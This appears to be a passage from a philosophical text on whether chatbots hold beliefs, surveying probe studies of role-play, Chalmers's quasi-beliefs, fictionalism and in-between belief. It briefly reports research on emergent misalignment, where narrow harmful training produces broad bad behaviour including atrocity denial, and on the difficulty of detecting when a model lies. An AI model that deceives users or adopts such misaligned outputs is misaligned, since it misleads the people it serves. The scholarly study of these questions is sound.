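Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for evidence inside the network. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that people accepted in each figure's lifetime, such as the claim that a substance called the aether carries light waves. A probe measured how true each statement was according to the network's internal representation, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When a prompt told the model to be Darwin, it took on his identity completely in its answers, but its representation of what was true changed little.

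Training could change more. The table shows how much the score of false statements rose after three kinds of training, and how the model treated these statements in conversation. In those conversations, the researchers challenged the model by replying that many experts disagreed.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2 per cent | 34.5 per cent |
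| A longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62.3 per cent | 70.1 per cent |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 per cent | 82 per cent |

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The last row therefore concerns different false statements, including denials of historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in a text. Slocum and colleagues also got a different result with prompts, since their simpler probes classified most of the prompted claims as true. The two groups measured different things and also used different prompts, one set arguing for a claim and the other asking the model to be someone who accepted it. People, too, respond differently to an argument than to an invitation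 to play a part.

These results suggest that role play is a matter of degree. A model prompted to play Darwin gives up his opinions easily. After enough training, the opinions survive challenges and guide other answers, and calling them part of an act becomes less natural. As Sturgeon and colleagues explain, Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it. The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a character, but developers train it into the weights at length, so it has a better claim to be real than the Darwin character does.

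In a 2025 paper, "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models", Chalmers also considered what sort of thing we are addressing. It is hard to say that Ana is talking to the weights, because the same weights are answering thousands of other people. A single believer taking part in all these conversations would believe both that the user's name is Ana and that it is Kurt. It is just as hard to say that she is talking to a particular computer, since different machines may produce successive replies. Chalmers's answer is that we talk to something tied to a single conversation, which lasts as long as the conversation's memory does.

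This seems right for the belief that the user is called Ana. But it also implies that Ana may have been talking to five different things in the experiments, since she asked her five questions in separate conversations. Their disagreement would then be no more irrational than a disagreement among five people. However, each of the five would still be inconsistent on its own if beliefs depend on what a speaker would say and do, and not just on what it has said so far. All five began with the same weights and no memories, so whichever one she asked directly would have given the party planner's answer if she had asked it about the party.

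It may be better to divide the pattern into three parts. What a model has learned about gravity or cakes is in the weights and affects every conversation. A trained persona affects most conversations. Ana's name is in the memory of only one conversation. An interpreter who wants to predict the next answer needs all three, just as she needs to know both what Kurt learned at school and what someone told him this morning. But Kurt is one continuous person who has learned both, whereas a chatbot's weights continue to exist without any particular conversation.

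### Whether quasi-beliefs are too cheap

Chalmers credits chatbots only with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which depend on behaviour alone, and does not claim that they really believe anything. He thinks this keeps many of the benefits of interpretivism without its drawbacks. We can use quasi-beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, and someone who thinks that real belief requires consciousness, a history or the right inner states can still accept that chatbots have quasi-beliefs.

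Chalmers did not intend quasi-beliefs as a sign of a mind, so it is no objection that even mindless things like Block's table have them. But a system has a quasi-belief only if interpreting it as having that belief predicts its behavior well in a wide range of cases. The model that learned about hot cakes therefore has a quasi-belief about baking, while Ana's chatbot may not have one about sugar. The rankings that did nothing to improve a model's essays would be weak evidence of quasi-desires.

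Attributing quasi-beliefs to chatbots doesn't settle whether they also have real beliefs, which was the original dispute. It also doesn't settle what fixes the content of a quasi-belief, since a chatbot's answers about sugar will fit as many strange interpretations as Karl's behaviour did.

DeVita thinks talk of quasi-beliefs is hollow because it uses psychological vocabulary without referring to any real psychology. His main objection is that interpretivism attributes mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's behavior by saying it wants to find the dust, but he thinks this does not describe what is happening in the machine. Words like "knows" and "believes" bring in assumptions about brains and living creatures, and may hide chatbot states that have no human counterpart.

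DeVita suggests describing chatbots with neutral diagrams, which he calls cognitive graphs. The counterpart of knowledge is a state in which a query leads to a body of information and then to an output. The counterpart of belief adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and the counterpart of desire adds an ordering of the possible outputs relative to a goal. This avoids the misleading words, but an encyclopedia with a good search function would have the counterpart of knowledge, so the new states are no harder to have than Chalmers's. The diagrams also include items of information about the Guggenheim Museum or the weather, and DeVita would need a theory of content to explain why the items are about these things.

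Fictionalists still say that chatbots think and believe things, but they treat this talk as make-believe. Fintan Mallory defended a view of this kind in "Fictionalism about Chatbots" (2023). When Ana says that the chatbot thinks sugar is harmless, she is doing something like a child who says that a tree stump is a bear. She can still be wrong about what the chatbot thinks, just as children who have agreed that stumps are bears can miscount the bears if they miss a stump. In practice, fictionalism is close to Chalmers's view, because both make such claims depend on real features of the chatbot and neither commits Ana to saying that it really believes anything.

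Many researchers attribute beliefs to a system whenever doing so helps them predict what it will do. Sturgeon and colleagues say they use "belief" as shorthand, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similar approach, but warns that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. This makes it hard to tell when a chatbot is lying, since it lies only if it believes something other than what it says. If Ana tells the chatbot that the sugar trials were fraudulent and it changes its answer, its beliefs may have changed, or it may be playing a part in a story in which the trials were fraudulent.

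### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject all this caution. They begin with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. They then argue that mental states come in networks, so a system with one has many others, and conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They deny that we are only pretending when we talk this way, because a child can stop pretending that stumps are bears, but people who use ChatGPT can't easily stop treating it as understanding them.

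Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Their objection applies to anyone who takes the experiments in this section as evidence against chatbot minds. Children make things up and refuse to defend them, and adults remember events that never happened, but we do not conclude that they have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who notice that people can't recall what happened 742 days ago and decide that people have no minds.

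This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses chatbots because of a few absurd mistakes. It is less effective against an interpretivist, who thinks the pattern of behaviour is part of what it is to have a belief. If the pattern breaks down badly enough, there is no belief left for the performance to express poorly. We also have other reasons to credit children with minds, such as their similarity to us. The main reason to credit a chatbot with beliefs is that it answers so well, so we lose part of that reason when its answers break down. The first observation is also disputed, since Searle's man would seem to understand the question about France too.

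### Cases in between

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued since 2001 that people are sometimes in between believing something and not believing it. On his account, to believe something is to fit a profile of dispositions to act, think and feel. In a 2010 paper he described Juliet, a white professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and she expects less of black students. Juliet fits part of the profile of someone who believes the races are equally intelligent. Schwitzgebel thinks there need be no further fact about what she really believes once we have described how she argues and reacts.

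This is a natural description of the model that used the false law of gravity in its calculations but could identify it as false in someone else's text. Ana can describe her chatbot the same way, since it denies that sugar makes children hyperactive when asked directly but doesn't take this into account when the subject is a party. Schwitzgebel's profile also includes feelings, such as surprise at discovering that one was wrong, so a chatbot without consciousness would fit it only partly even if its answers never varied.

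This account could make the question too easy, since we can call every awkward case an in-between one. It is informative only if we can also find clear cases, as we can for people. Juliet has no mixed dispositions about whether she has hands or where she works, and her one conflict is an exception among thousands of firm beliefs. The experiments with implanted claims suggest that language models have a firm background too, because claims that contradicted basic science were the hardest to implant.

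People and chatbots differ more in what happens after someone points out a conflict. If a colleague tells Juliet how she treats her students, she may be ashamed, watch herself for a few months, and slowly change. Her efforts show that her mistakes violate her own standards, as Davidson thought any irrational thinker's mistakes must. A chatbot will often admit a contradiction as soon as Ana mentions it, and answer consistently for the rest of the conversation. But unless the system keeps a note of the correction or its developers train it on the exchange, it will give the next user who plans a birthday party the same advice about the cake.
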